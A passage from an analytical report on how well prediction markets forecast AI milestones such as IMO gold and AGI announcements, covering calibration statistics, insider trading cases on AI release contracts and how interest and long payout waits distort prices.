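The price should therefore fall from 27 cents in January to under 3 cents in December even if nobody learns anything about AI. If the contract ends in No, the forecast's Brier score would improve from 0.07 to 0.0007 over the same period, so a late price on such a contract is poor evidence of foresight.

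### Eleven questions with clear answers

Prices from before the outcome are easy to find for only a few topics, including the IMO and AGI contracts. The table below covers these and several other AI questions. To be included, a question had to concern an AI result, release or announcement, and have a clear outcome and at least one price or forecast from before it. The cases are not a random sample.

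The table omits two questions about high FrontierMath scores because no earlier price was available for either. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. Polymarket's *AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025* drew $191,000 of trading, and no model came close to that score. The table shows the prices nearest to 90, 30 and 7 days before each outcome, with their dates, because the available prices are too scattered to use those exact days throughout.

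In February 2025, traders in a small Manifold market with cash prizes, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, gave a 59% chance that the best score would reach 50% by the end of the year. On 21 December, the top score on the benchmark's three easier tiers was 40.7%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*. Traders had given a 12% chance to a score between 40% and 45%.

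Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition* paid out if none of five events happened between 19 September and 31 December 2025. The events included a 90% score on FrontierMath, an 85% score on ARC-AGI-2 (an earlier set of ARC Prize's puzzles) and AI being named *Time*'s Person of the Year. Another was an IMO gold medal, although the next Olympiad was not until summer 2026.

For the leaderboard contracts, Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31* lists the prices at which leading traders bought, but not when they bought. One bought No at 97.8 cents, implying a 2% chance for OpenAI, and another at 26.8 cents, implying 73%. Google had the top model on August 31.

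| Question | Platform | Price or forecast | When | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Go program beats a professional | Metaculus | 30% | before AlphaGo played Fan Hui | Yes | 0.49 |
| AI reaches IMO gold by end of 2025 | Manifold | 82%, then 45% | about two months and one week before | Yes | 0.03, then 0.30 |
| AI reaches gold at IMO 2025 (smaller market) | Manifold | 69%, then 52% | before the result, undated | Yes | 0.10, then 0.23 |
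| IMO gold in 2025, according to two prize websites | Polymarket | about 30% | before the result, undated | No | 0.09 |
| FrontierMath score of at least 50% by end of 2025 | Manifold | 59% | ten months before | No | 0.35 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Polymarket | 27% | early 2025 | No | 0.07 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Kalshi | 24% | early 2025 | No | 0.06 |
| OpenAI has the top model at end of August 2025 | Polymarket | 2% to 73% | undated | No | 0.00 to 0.54 |
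| None of five AI events by end of 2025 | Polymarket | 99.9% | last trades | Yes | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra public by 31 August 2026 | Polymarket | 13% | two weeks before | No | 0.02 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 score of at least 80% in 2026 | Manifold | 98.9% | June 2026 | Yes | 0.00 |

The table leaves out the Astra contracts for 15 and 30 September because OpenAI opened access to the model in stages, so the contracts' outcomes could depend on who counts as the public.

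The average Brier score is 0.16 if we exclude the August leaderboard contract and use the later price wherever there are two. That is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Using the earlier IMO prices instead would lower the average to 0.12, while dropping the two contracts that were already above 98% would raise it to 0.20. With so few contracts, the record can look anywhere from good to slightly better than guessing, depending on which contracts and prices are counted.

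Leaderboard prices can also reverse within months. In December 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By about 10 June, Google's chance for the end of that month had fallen to 6% and Anthropic's had risen to 91%, according to a list of contracts on Polymarket's page *Will GPT-5 be released by August 5*. If Google did lose, the December forecast for June has a Brier score of 0.42. One loss at 65% would not prove that the forecast was mistaken, but it is a reason to be careful with six-month forecasts, since a single release can change which company leads the ranking.

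### Schwarz's 6,797 markets

Dan Schwarz's study in Asterisk has far more data, though most of it concerns politics, war and the economy. He began with about 194,000 markets that Kalshi and Polymarket ran between January 2024 and 8 March 2026, and added a sample of older Kalshi markets for comparison. He then removed sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment, weather, company earnings and similar categories, which left 13,500 markets.

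He then used AI tools from his own company, FutureSearch, to pick out the markets whose prices might help someone who wasn't betting. To qualify, a market had to help people monitor risks, interpret news, plan around government policy, judge leaders' claims, or learn something new, such as when an AI milestone will arrive. This left 6,797 markets, of which 5,703 had settled and 1,094 were still trading.

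Schwarz measured accuracy with the Brier score and with a calibration error. If 100 markets are at 70% and only 60 of the events happen, the calibration error for that group is 10 percentage points.

The link between heavier trading and accuracy appeared only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of his sample. He found it on both exchanges and in the markets he had set aside as useless to readers. He suggests that the busiest shorter markets may cover entertaining topics that attract poorly informed traders, or that a few people may be betting thousands of dollars each, in which case high volume would not mean many traders.

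Most leaderboard contracts run for a week or a month, a range in which Schwarz found no benefit from extra money. Contracts on a benchmark score or an AGI announcement often run longer, and at those lengths he found that markets with more money had more accurate prices. This is only a correlation, however. People may trade more on questions that already have a lot of good public information, and that information could be what makes the prices accurate.

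Accuracy in the potentially useful markets improved until early 2025 and has since slipped slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Trading in them peaked at $534 million a month around the American election of November 2024, when the median market drew $81,000. By early 2026 the total was about $466 million a month and the median had almost halved, to $42,000. Prediction markets as a whole grew enormously over the same period, so the new money evidently went to other markets.

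Schwarz's example of a thin market on a technical subject is a set of weekly COVID-19 contracts that Kalshi launched in 2021, which averaged $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them put the chance of more than 35,000 cases in Germany at 3%. Cases did exceed that number, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.94. Some AI contracts have attracted much more money. A contract on a 90% FrontierMath score drew $191,000 and Polymarket's five-event contract drew $211,000, both several times Schwarz's median. Too little trading therefore can't fully explain bad AI forecasts, and for the $1 million IMO contract, the wording mattered far more.

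He is most critical of the AI markets, where people bet $25 million on which lab would have the top model. He considers them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier of AI models, a business partner or a regulation. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI cover too short a period to inform a decision and rely on Arena's votes, which he says AI experts don't consider a credible measure.

Schwarz's criticism is of the questions, since he doesn't report a separate accuracy score for the AI markets. Their prices may be good forecasts of next week's Arena table and still be useless to a company signing a three-year contract. Schwarz's company sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of human markets, though he also built one at Google. He ends by predicting that people will soon prefer to ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the future.

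### Forecasts without trading

Prices can be compared with forecasts from people who don't trade. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

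Manifold's FrontierMath market took its question from this survey, but its traders did less well than the survey's respondents. The traders made their forecasts later. OpenAI had announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and Manifold's market used new score ranges because AI had already beaten expectations on the benchmark. Traders seem to have assumed that another jump like that would follow within the year.

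The survey's good result doesn't imply that experts in general, or traders, would have done as well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey helps to track a particular view of the future, in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and serious risks. People who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI more closely than the average forecaster.

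In February 2021, Metaculus's median date for an AI that could pass the tests for "weakly general" AI was 2036, with half of the probability between 2029 and 2059, according to Astral Codex Ten. By August 2025 the median was April 2027, but by July 2026 it had moved later, to August 2028. The expected wait grew from 20 months to 25 over those 11 months.

Yet AI models were improving quickly on hard tests. The top score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 18.8% in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the corrected version in September 2026. The forecast most likely moved later because the question uses an unusual set of tests that AI companies have little reason to attempt. Metaculus's forecast for a more demanding definition of AGI moved earlier, from May 2033 in December 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. The first forecast alone would have suggested that AI progress was slowing.

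*Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, whom the institute surveys repeatedly. The institute reported one result as the probabilities that respondents gave to different scenarios, but it had not asked them for probabilities. A reader soon pointed out the problem, comparing it to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is very different from giving them a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed its wording.

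In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is more worrying than the AI Digest survey's finding, but the two are compatible because they cover different people, questions and periods. Together they suggest that surveying people instead of having them trade does not remove the errors, and that the results depend heavily on who is surveyed.

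### Do the errors run one way?

Many people who follow these forecasts believe that forecasters expect benchmark results too late, and product releases and declarations of AGI too early. If that were reliably true, a reader could correct the prices by adjusting them up for benchmarks and down for releases and AGI declarations.

The history of IMO forecasts supports the claim about benchmarks. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the median predicted date for an AI gold medal as 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. It happened in 2025, so all four forecasts were too late, and each revision moved the date earlier. A good forecast should move in both directions, because a forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next year should predict it now.

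Individuals also underestimated AI's progress. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's IMO project, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems much easier than the IMO's, by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Mikhail Samin, who bet in 2023 that AI would win an IMO gold by 2027, said the IMO markets had been "incredibly underpriced".

Forecasts made several years ahead may well have underestimated the pace of progress, but forecasts for the coming year have missed in both directions. Manifold's traders overestimated the FrontierMath scores of 2025. One forecaster discussed in *2025 in AI predictions* expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best was 37.2%.

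Releases and announcements came later than some traders expected. OpenAI did not announce AGI in 2025, and it did not release Astra in August 2026. In June 2026, Manifold's traders put the chance that OpenAI would go public that year at 78%. By late November, Kalshi's traders put the chance that it would even announce a listing by June 2027 at only 28%, which implies a still lower chance of a listing by December. But Manifold's traders had also given a 94% chance that Anthropic would go public, which it did.

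These cases can mislead, because any price above zero looks too high when the event doesn't happen. By that measure, the 13% price on Astra's release by August was 13 percentage points too high. Testing for bias requires adding up the probabilities of many milestones and comparing the total with the number that happened.

For the ten questions in the table with a usable price, the probabilities that the milestone would happen add up to 3.8, and four of the milestones happened, so there is no sign of a general bias. (For Polymarket's five-event contract, the total includes the 0.1% chance that at least one of the events would happen.)

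Splitting the questions by type gives a hint of the supposed bias, with prices too low for contests and benchmarks and too high for releases and AGI. The probabilities for the six questions on contests and benchmarks add up to 3.1, and four of those milestones happened. The probabilities for the three on releases and AGI add up to 0.6, and none happened. But both gaps are small. Even if Polymarket's 27% on AGI and 13% on Astra were exactly right, and the two events were independent, there would be a 64% chance (0.73 × 0.87) that neither happened. A reader who corrected prices for this supposed bias would have very little evidence for doing so.

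### How many questions would settle it?

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how little one outcome can prove. Yudkowsky had given IMO gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his view by two to one. Someone who had thought the two equally good at forecasting AI would now think it about 67% likely that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. Christiano had worked this out in advance, calling it one "bit" of credit, and wished they had made more bets.

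Calibration needs many more. Suppose contracts priced at 70 cents really pay out 70% of the time. In a sample of n independent contracts, the share that pays out will usually differ from 70% by about

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

For ten contracts priced near 70 cents, the standard error of the share that resolve "yes" is 14 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 28 points. A sample that size could not distinguish well-calibrated prices from prices that were 20 points too high. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 80 such contracts, and the table has only one.

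AI contracts are also far from independent. Three of the questions in the table depended on the same exam, and two depended on the same possible announcement. Contracts on different benchmarks can also depend on the same few models, so one unexpectedly good model could make them all pay out at once.

Statisticians can allow for this by calculating how many independent questions a correlated set is worth. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth

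n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.2 between outcomes, 80 contracts provide about as much information as five independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to about 41. Adding similar contracts hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent contracts can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and here that limit is five. An exchange could therefore list hundreds of contracts on next year's models and we would still know little about their calibration. A useful test would need results from several generations of models and from companies whose successes and failures don't all coincide, which will take years to collect.

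## Who trades on AI contracts, and what do insiders do to the price?

Few people trade any single AI contract. About 1,300 accounts traded about $2 million on whether OpenAI would release its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025, according to Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?*, a page that tracks the Polymarket contract. For a contract on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0, Struct counts 3,810 accounts and $5 million in trades. That is roughly $1,300 to $1,500 per account, though there were probably a few large traders and many people betting small amounts. In a market this small, a few people who know the answer can move the price a long way.

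Engineers, lawyers, marketing staff and outside testers all prepare for an AI release, so some people, perhaps a few hundred, always know the date before the public does. Sometimes many more people have access to inside information. Prosecutors charged a Google engineer with betting on the company's unpublished list of most-searched people, which Google said he had found with "a tool available to all employees", CBS News reported in *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*.

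Event contracts are also a better way than shares to profit from this kind of secret. Knowing that Gemini will come out on Tuesday instead of Friday barely helps predict the share price of Google's parent company. But someone who buys Yes contracts on a Tuesday release at 40 cents makes 60 cents on each within days. The sums are much smaller than in share trading, because anyone who tried to stake millions would push the price close to $1 before they finished buying. In December 2025, four accounts together made just over $13,000 by betting on a new OpenAI model shortly before GPT-5.2 came out, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

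### The dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length, but few details are confirmed. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". A spokesperson said company policy forbids this. OpenAI did not name the employee or give any details of the trades.

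The other suspected cases of insider trading are inferences by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, from Polymarket's public ledger. The ledger shows the trades of every wallet (an account for holding cryptocurrency) but not who owns it. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors including the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The bets were on the launch dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

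In the most striking case, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before the browser launch. That is about $24,000 each, some 15 times the average for the GPT-5 contract. Chance is unlikely to explain these bets, but one person could own all 13 wallets, and a group could have acted on a leak to the press. It would also help to know how many new wallets placed large bets on OpenAI launches and lost, because a search that starts from winning bets will always find some that look informed.

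Other flagged trades are weaker evidence. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again. An insider might have done that, but so might anyone who thought the board would back down. OpenAI has not connected the employee it fired with any of the 60 wallets.

### The week of GPT-5

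Polymarket also had a contract on the week OpenAI would release GPT-5. Its price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), which checked how early news of a release might reach the bond market. By the start of launch week, traders gave a 75% chance of release by Sunday 10 August, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*.

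Digital Money Box mentions speculation that large purchases from new accounts came from insiders. It also lists public reasons for the rise. Altman had appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast and commented on X, and details had leaked to the press. Someone who followed this news closely could have bought without having any contacts at OpenAI. No one can tell from the price alone whether the buyers were insiders, because an insider's order looks the same as a well-informed outsider's.

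The forecast was good by then, whoever was buying. A 75% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.06. But it is hard to say who needed the forecast that late. A rival planning its own announcement could have used a few days' warning, but most companies would have wanted the date months earlier.

### What an insider costs a market maker

If a market's only purpose is to forecast, there is a good case for letting insiders trade. They know the most, and their trades make the public price reflect information their employer is keeping secret. For instance, a few trades by OpenAI's mathematics team before the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad might have corrected Manifold's low price for an AI gold medal.

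Someone has to take the other side of an insider's trade. Often this is a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at all times and profits from the spread between the two prices. Suppose public news supports a 40% chance that a model will be released by Friday, and the market maker bids 38 cents for a Yes contract and asks 42. Ordinary traders are as likely to buy as to sell, and the market maker expects to earn 2 cents from each of them.

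An insider knows the answer. If the release is coming, the insider buys at 42 cents and the market maker loses 58. If it isn't, the insider sells at 38 cents a claim that turns out to be worthless, and the market maker loses 38. The expected loss on each contract traded with an insider is

0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 38 = 46 cents

One such trade wipes out the profit on 23 ordinary ones. If insiders place one order in ten, then over 100 single-contract orders the market maker earns $1.80 from ordinary traders and loses $4.60 to insiders. To break even, the market maker would have to bid about 35 cents and ask about 45. If insiders place three orders in ten, the break-even prices are about 26 and 55 cents. An outsider who has done good research and thinks the chance is 50% then has no reason to trade. As outsiders leave, insiders make up a larger share of orders, so the spread has to widen again. The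 market maker may do best to stop quoting prices.

In the same example, the insiders' information reaches the price through the balance of purchases and sales. With one order in ten from an insider, 55% of orders will be purchases if the release is coming and 45% if it isn't. Each purchase should therefore raise the market maker's odds on a release by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, and each sale should lower them by the same factor. Ten more purchases than sales raise the estimate from 40% to about 83%, even though the market maker never learns which buyers were insiders.

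The harm insiders do to earlier prices depends on when they learn something. Six months before a launch, the company may not have picked a date, so its employees have less of an advantage, though they would know if training had gone badly. Market makers face more risk once the company picks a date. Outsiders can't see when that happens, so a cautious market maker will keep the spread wide well before then.

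Insiders' effect on the price also depends on how common they are, which the OpenAI evidence does not settle. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions over almost three years, whereas the contract on GPT-5 for 7 August alone had 10,502 transactions. Insiders can matter even if they make few of the trades, because they bet more than other people and market makers' losses depend on the amount bet. The $309,486 bet on the browser launch would have been about 15% of all the money traded on that GPT-5 contract.

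*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million on contracts related to the company's internal information between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. If so, that money came from other traders. Prosecutors wrote that Spagnuolo, "unlike the counterparties to his trades", knew the outcome in advance, as quoted in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026).

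### Rules and prosecutions

Polymarket and Kalshi both forbid insider trading. Kalshi has its own investigators, who check customers against employment records, social media and lists of campaign staff. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 after he traded about $4,000, with near-perfect success, on videos by his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast.

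Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The trading around OpenAI's browser launch only partly supports this. Anyone could see the trades, but months later outsiders still had not identified who owned the wallets.

An executive who trades shares on secret news breaches a duty to the shareholders. An event contract has no shareholders, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, relies on the theory of misappropriation, which National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains as trading on information in breach of a duty to its source. An OpenAI engineer who uses secret news to bet on a launch date breaks the law because the bet wrongs OpenAI. Unfairness to the person who sold the contract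 does not by itself make the trade illegal.

OpenAI could apparently bet on its own launch date without committing insider trading, because it would be using its own information and betraying nobody. The nearest precedent is the case of George Santos, a former congressman who allegedly traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC charged him with manipulation rather than insider trading, because he had allegedly made misleading statements about his plans, and the case has since settled. An AI company that traded on a launch while hinting at a false date would presumably risk the same charge. The exchanges can close some of this gap, since several prohibit more than federal law does, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026).

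By October 2026 the CFTC had brought four such cases, and none concerned an AI model. Besides Spagnuolo and Santos, the defendants were Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of making about $400,000 by betting on the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, and Gabriel Perez, who operated President Donald Trump's teleprompter. Perez agreed to give up his profits of $107,500, pay a $65,000 fine and stay out of the markets for three years, according to HeadTopics' *Kalshi Bans Trump Statement Bets After CFTC Enforcement Action*. Kalshi then stopped offering contracts on what Trump will say. Doing the same for AI would mean dropping contracts on release dates, which are among the few AI contracts that attract much money.

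The CFTC's authority to pursue trades on AI releases depends on event contracts being "swaps", which generally requires the event to have some possible economic consequence. AI contracts should pass this test more easily than the ones in Spagnuolo's case, because a new OpenAI model has far more obvious commercial effects than a list of popular searches. On 26 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the charges against Van Dyke but left for trial the question of whether event contracts are swaps (Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). The trial was due to start on 7 December (The Straits Times, *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*). To settle the question, the CFTC has proposed adding event contracts to its definition of a swap (Legal 500, *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style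 Gambling*, 2026).

The other question is whether US law covers trades made abroad. Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland, and his lawyers argue that he traded outside the United States, on a platform that was supposed to block Americans. Prosecutors reply that Google is an American company and that some of the people who lost to him were in the United States despite the block. If the defence wins, an employee of an AI company who trades from abroad may risk little more than losing their job.

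Several states say the exchanges are running illegal gambling businesses, a dispute that could reach the Supreme Court. On 3 December the CFTC proposed further rules, which The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) summarises. They deal mainly with deceptive marketing and the safekeeping of customers' money, so they would do little about insiders trading on a leaked launch date.

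### AI systems as traders

Programs also trade on these exchanges, and some of them use language models to read the news and estimate probabilities. A market maker loses as much money to a program that reads OpenAI's announcement two seconds before everyone else as to an employee who knew the day before. But the public gains more from the employee's trades, which can move the price days before the news, than from the program's, which move it two seconds sooner than it would have moved anyway.

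A trading program can profit without being good at forecasting. If one trader offers a Yes at 48 cents and another offers a No at 49, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. It can also spot when a contract on a release "by 15 September" costs less than one on the same release "by 31 August", even though any release that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one, and trade until the prices are consistent. These trades help anyone reading a timeline from the prices, but they add no new information about AI.

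Traders can also earn high returns by luck. Suppose 1,000 people each run a program that bets $1 at a time on 20 independent contracts, all fairly priced at 50 cents. About 21 of the programs will win at least 15 bets and earn a return of 50% or more, and we are likely to hear mostly from their owners. A founder's claim about returns is therefore weak evidence of skill without a complete list of dated trades, after fees, that includes the losing accounts. Schwarz's prediction that people will soon turn to Claude for forecasts can't substitute for that record either.

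A model trained in 2026 may have GPT-5's release date in its training data, so a test of its accuracy should count only forecasts made before the outcome. Even then, the model could match the market's Brier score by copying the market's price. A better test of whether it adds information is whether the average of its forecast and the price is more accurate than the price alone.

A crowd of such programs may add less information than its size suggests, because programs that rely on similar models and read the same articles will make similar errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the formula for correlated questions in the previous section makes 100 programs worth about two independent forecasters. The programs could also copy insiders. Polymarket's ledger is public, so a program could easily watch for new wallets that place large bets on a launch and buy whatever they buy.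 The price would then reflect the insiders' information sooner, but it would also respond sooner to decoy bets, placed by someone willing to lose a few thousand dollars on them to profit from the programs that followed.

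## How does a long wait for the payout distort the price?

Someone who buys an event contract pays today and collects only when the contract settles. A week's delay hardly matters, but someone buying a contract that settles in 2030 could instead earn several years of interest on a government bond, so they will want a lower price.

Suppose a safe bond pays interest at a rate of r a year, and the exchange pays nothing on the money in its customers' positions. A dollar that is certain to arrive in T years is then worth at most

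1 / (1 + r)^T

today, because that amount, put in the bond, would also grow to a dollar. At 4% for five years, it comes to 82 cents.

As a result, a contract on an event that can't happen may trade well above zero. The No is sure to pay $1 in five years, but a buyer who pays more than 82 cents for it would earn more from the bond. Since the Yes and No prices add up to $1, the Yes can trade at up to about 18 cents without making the No a better investment than the bond. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that the event had an 18% chance of happening.

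The limit falls as the deadline approaches, to 11 cents with three years left and under 4 cents with one year left. A fall in price from 18 cents to 4 over four years may therefore not reflect any news about the milestone.

### What a price of 44 cents allows

The same reasoning applies to events that might happen. A trader who gives an event probability p will pay at most p / (1 + r)^T for a Yes and (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T for a No. If both amounts are below the market prices, the trader does nothing, even if they think the price is wrong. When the Yes costs π, this is true of everyone whose probability lies between

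1 − (1 − π)(1 + r)^T and π(1 + r)^T

The gap between these limits is (1 + r)^T − 1, whatever the price. For a five-year wait at 4% a year, it is almost 22 percentage points.

In April 2026, Solflare showed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 44%, about 3.7 years before the deadline. If Kalshi paid no interest, a price of 44 cents would fit any probability from 35% to 51%. The upper limit is probably a little too high, because a Yes should pay soon after an announcement, while a No pays only at the end of 2029. If an announcement came halfway through the period on average, the upper limit would be 47%.

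The cost of waiting also depends on how much money each side puts in. On a five-year contract priced at 10 cents, a Yes buyer gives up about 2 cents of interest, while a No buyer, who pays 90 cents, gives up almost 20. Betting against a remote milestone therefore costs more in lost interest than betting on it, so the prices of remote milestones are more likely to be too high than too low. At 44 cents, the two sides put in similar amounts, so there is little reason to adjust the price in either direction.

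A long wait can also leave obvious pricing errors uncorrected. On 28 March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) showed Kalshi's any-company contract at 51% for an announcement before April 2028 but 48% for one before July 2028. The price for the later deadline should be at least as high. A trader could buy the July Yes for 48 cents and the April No for 49, a total of 97 cents, and be sure of getting back at least $1. But if no announcement came, the dollar would arrive only after two years, a return of about 1.5% a year. Unless the exchange paid interest, a bond would return more than this trade. Empiricrafting argues that traders in long-term contracts need to earn at least the risk-free rate, so their incentive to trade weakens as the payout gets further away.

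### Interest on open positions

An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the money in its customers' positions. The distortion then depends roughly on the gap between the return a trader could get elsewhere and the rate the exchange pays. If the bond pays 4% and the exchange pays 3.5%, the gap is half a percentage point, and a sure dollar in five years is worth about 97.5 cents. The impossible event can then trade at no more than about 2.5 cents, instead of 18.

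Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions on 10 October 2024, at 4.05% a year. It told customers they would no longer have to choose between earning interest at a bank and making a trade. By November 2026 the rate had fallen to 3.50%, according to Kalshi's published terms. Kalshi calculates interest daily on a customer's cash and positions, with positions valued at the last traded price, and pays it monthly. Positions in all event contracts earn interest, including those on AI. To qualify, a customer must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250.

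That rate is competitive with what small investors can earn on idle cash. Robinhood offered 3.35% in June 2026 to customers who paid for a $5 monthly subscription or had the company manage their investments, according to its *High-Yield Cash Program interest rate (APY)*. An American with spare cash therefore loses almost nothing by holding a Kalshi contract until the payout. But Kalshi can change its rate at any time, so someone who buys a 2030 contract can't lock in today's rate the way a bond buyer can.

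Polymarket's terms are much narrower. It pays a "holding reward" of 4.00% a year, but only in selected markets. In March 2026 it listed 13 eligible events, all political and none about AI, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. The company samples positions at a random moment each hour, values them at the midpoint between bid and ask, and pays the reward daily from its own treasury. It can change the rate or cap the total. In May, Polymarket Guide's *Rewards* still gave the rate as 4% and used only political examples.

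Polymarket's worked example adds up a trader's Yes and No contracts in the same market to calculate the reward, so a person could apparently buy one of each for about $1 and collect 4% a year whoever wins the election. The reward therefore pays people to wait without pushing the price towards either side. Unless Polymarket extends it to AI, anyone who buys one of its AI contracts bears the full cost of waiting.

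The table applies the formula to the three prices Solflare showed in April 2026. It treats every payout as arriving at the deadline and leaves out fees.

| OpenAI announces AGI | Price | Trader wants 4%, exchange pays nothing | Trader wants 4%, exchange pays 3.5% | Trader wants 10%, exchange pays 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 2027 | 15% | 13% to 15% | 15% | 11% to 16% |
| before 2028 | 26% | 21% to 28% | 25% to 26% | 18% to 29% |
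| before 2030 | 44% | 35% to 51% | 43% to 45% | 29% to 56% |

The last column matters because few professional traders would be satisfied with a bond's return. A fund that expects to make 10% a year on its other trades won't tie up money until 2030 to correct a price that is 10 points too high, even with Kalshi's interest. Some traders now have a better use for their money on Kalshi itself, which is running a limited promotion that pays 7% on positions in perpetual futures (contracts on assets such as bitcoin and gold that have no expiry date).

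The size of the possible error therefore depends on who has enough money to move the price. If many patient American savers were trading the 2030 contract, they would keep its price within about a point of their own estimate of the probability. If only funds and foreigners, who earn no interest on Kalshi, had large sums to trade, the price could be off by 10 points or more.

### Fees, spreads and early sales

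A trader pays a fee once, however long they hold the contract, while the interest they give up grows with the wait. Suppose the fee for buying a No at 56 cents is 1 cent, or 1.8% of the stake. Spread over 3.7 years, that is about half a percent a year, much less than the interest the trader would give up at 4%. On a contract that settles next week, the fee is still 1 cent, but the lost interest is less than a tenth of a cent.

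Short contracts can also have badly distorted prices, for reasons other than the wait. In February 2021, Polymarket's traders gave Donald Trump a 6% chance of being president again by 31 March. Buying No at 94 cents would have returned over 6% in seven weeks, far more than any bond would pay. Astral Codex Ten's writer tried to make the bet but couldn't get his money onto the exchange. A security code never arrived, and funds he sent by another route still hadn't appeared two days later.

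The spread can also matter more than the wait. In early 2026, Octagon AI listed the "before 2030" contract at 48 cents for a Yes and 57 cents for a No, which add up to $1.05. Given the interest Kalshi pays and the alternative of a 4% bond, a trader who thought the chance was between 42% and 49% would have had no reason to buy either side. Most of that seven-point range came from the spread.

Traders don't have to hold a contract until it settles. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of an announcement before 2030 is 35% when the price is 44 cents. If they buy a No for 56 cents and hold it to settlement, the expected payout of 65 cents barely beats a 4% bond if the exchange pays no interest. But if they expect other traders to agree with them within six months, they can plan to sell the No for 65 cents then, making 16% in half a year. A long-term price can therefore be corrected much faster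 than the wait suggests, as long as traders expect news that will change minds.

Early selling can also move the price away from the probability. A trader who thinks OpenAI will never announce AGI might still buy a Yes at 44 cents before a big product launch, hoping to sell it at 50 to someone more excited. That trader is forecasting next month's price rather than what OpenAI will do by 2030. The plan is expensive, though. At Octagon's prices, someone who bought a Yes for 48 cents and immediately resold it could get only 43 cents, a loss equal to more than two years of interest at 4%.

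Some prices must depend heavily on interest and resale. In an extreme case, Kalshi has a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first. In April 2026, traders were bidding 10 cents for a Yes and asking 13, according to *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of the exchange's contracts. Someone who bought a No at 90 cents could gain at most 10 cents. If the contract took 30 years to settle, that would be about 0.35% a year on top of any interest. Probably few of the buyers plan to hold it until then.

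Reselling the contract before it pays out doesn't remove the cost of waiting, because the next buyer also has to wait or find another buyer, and will want a return for the time they hold it.

### If the exchange closes

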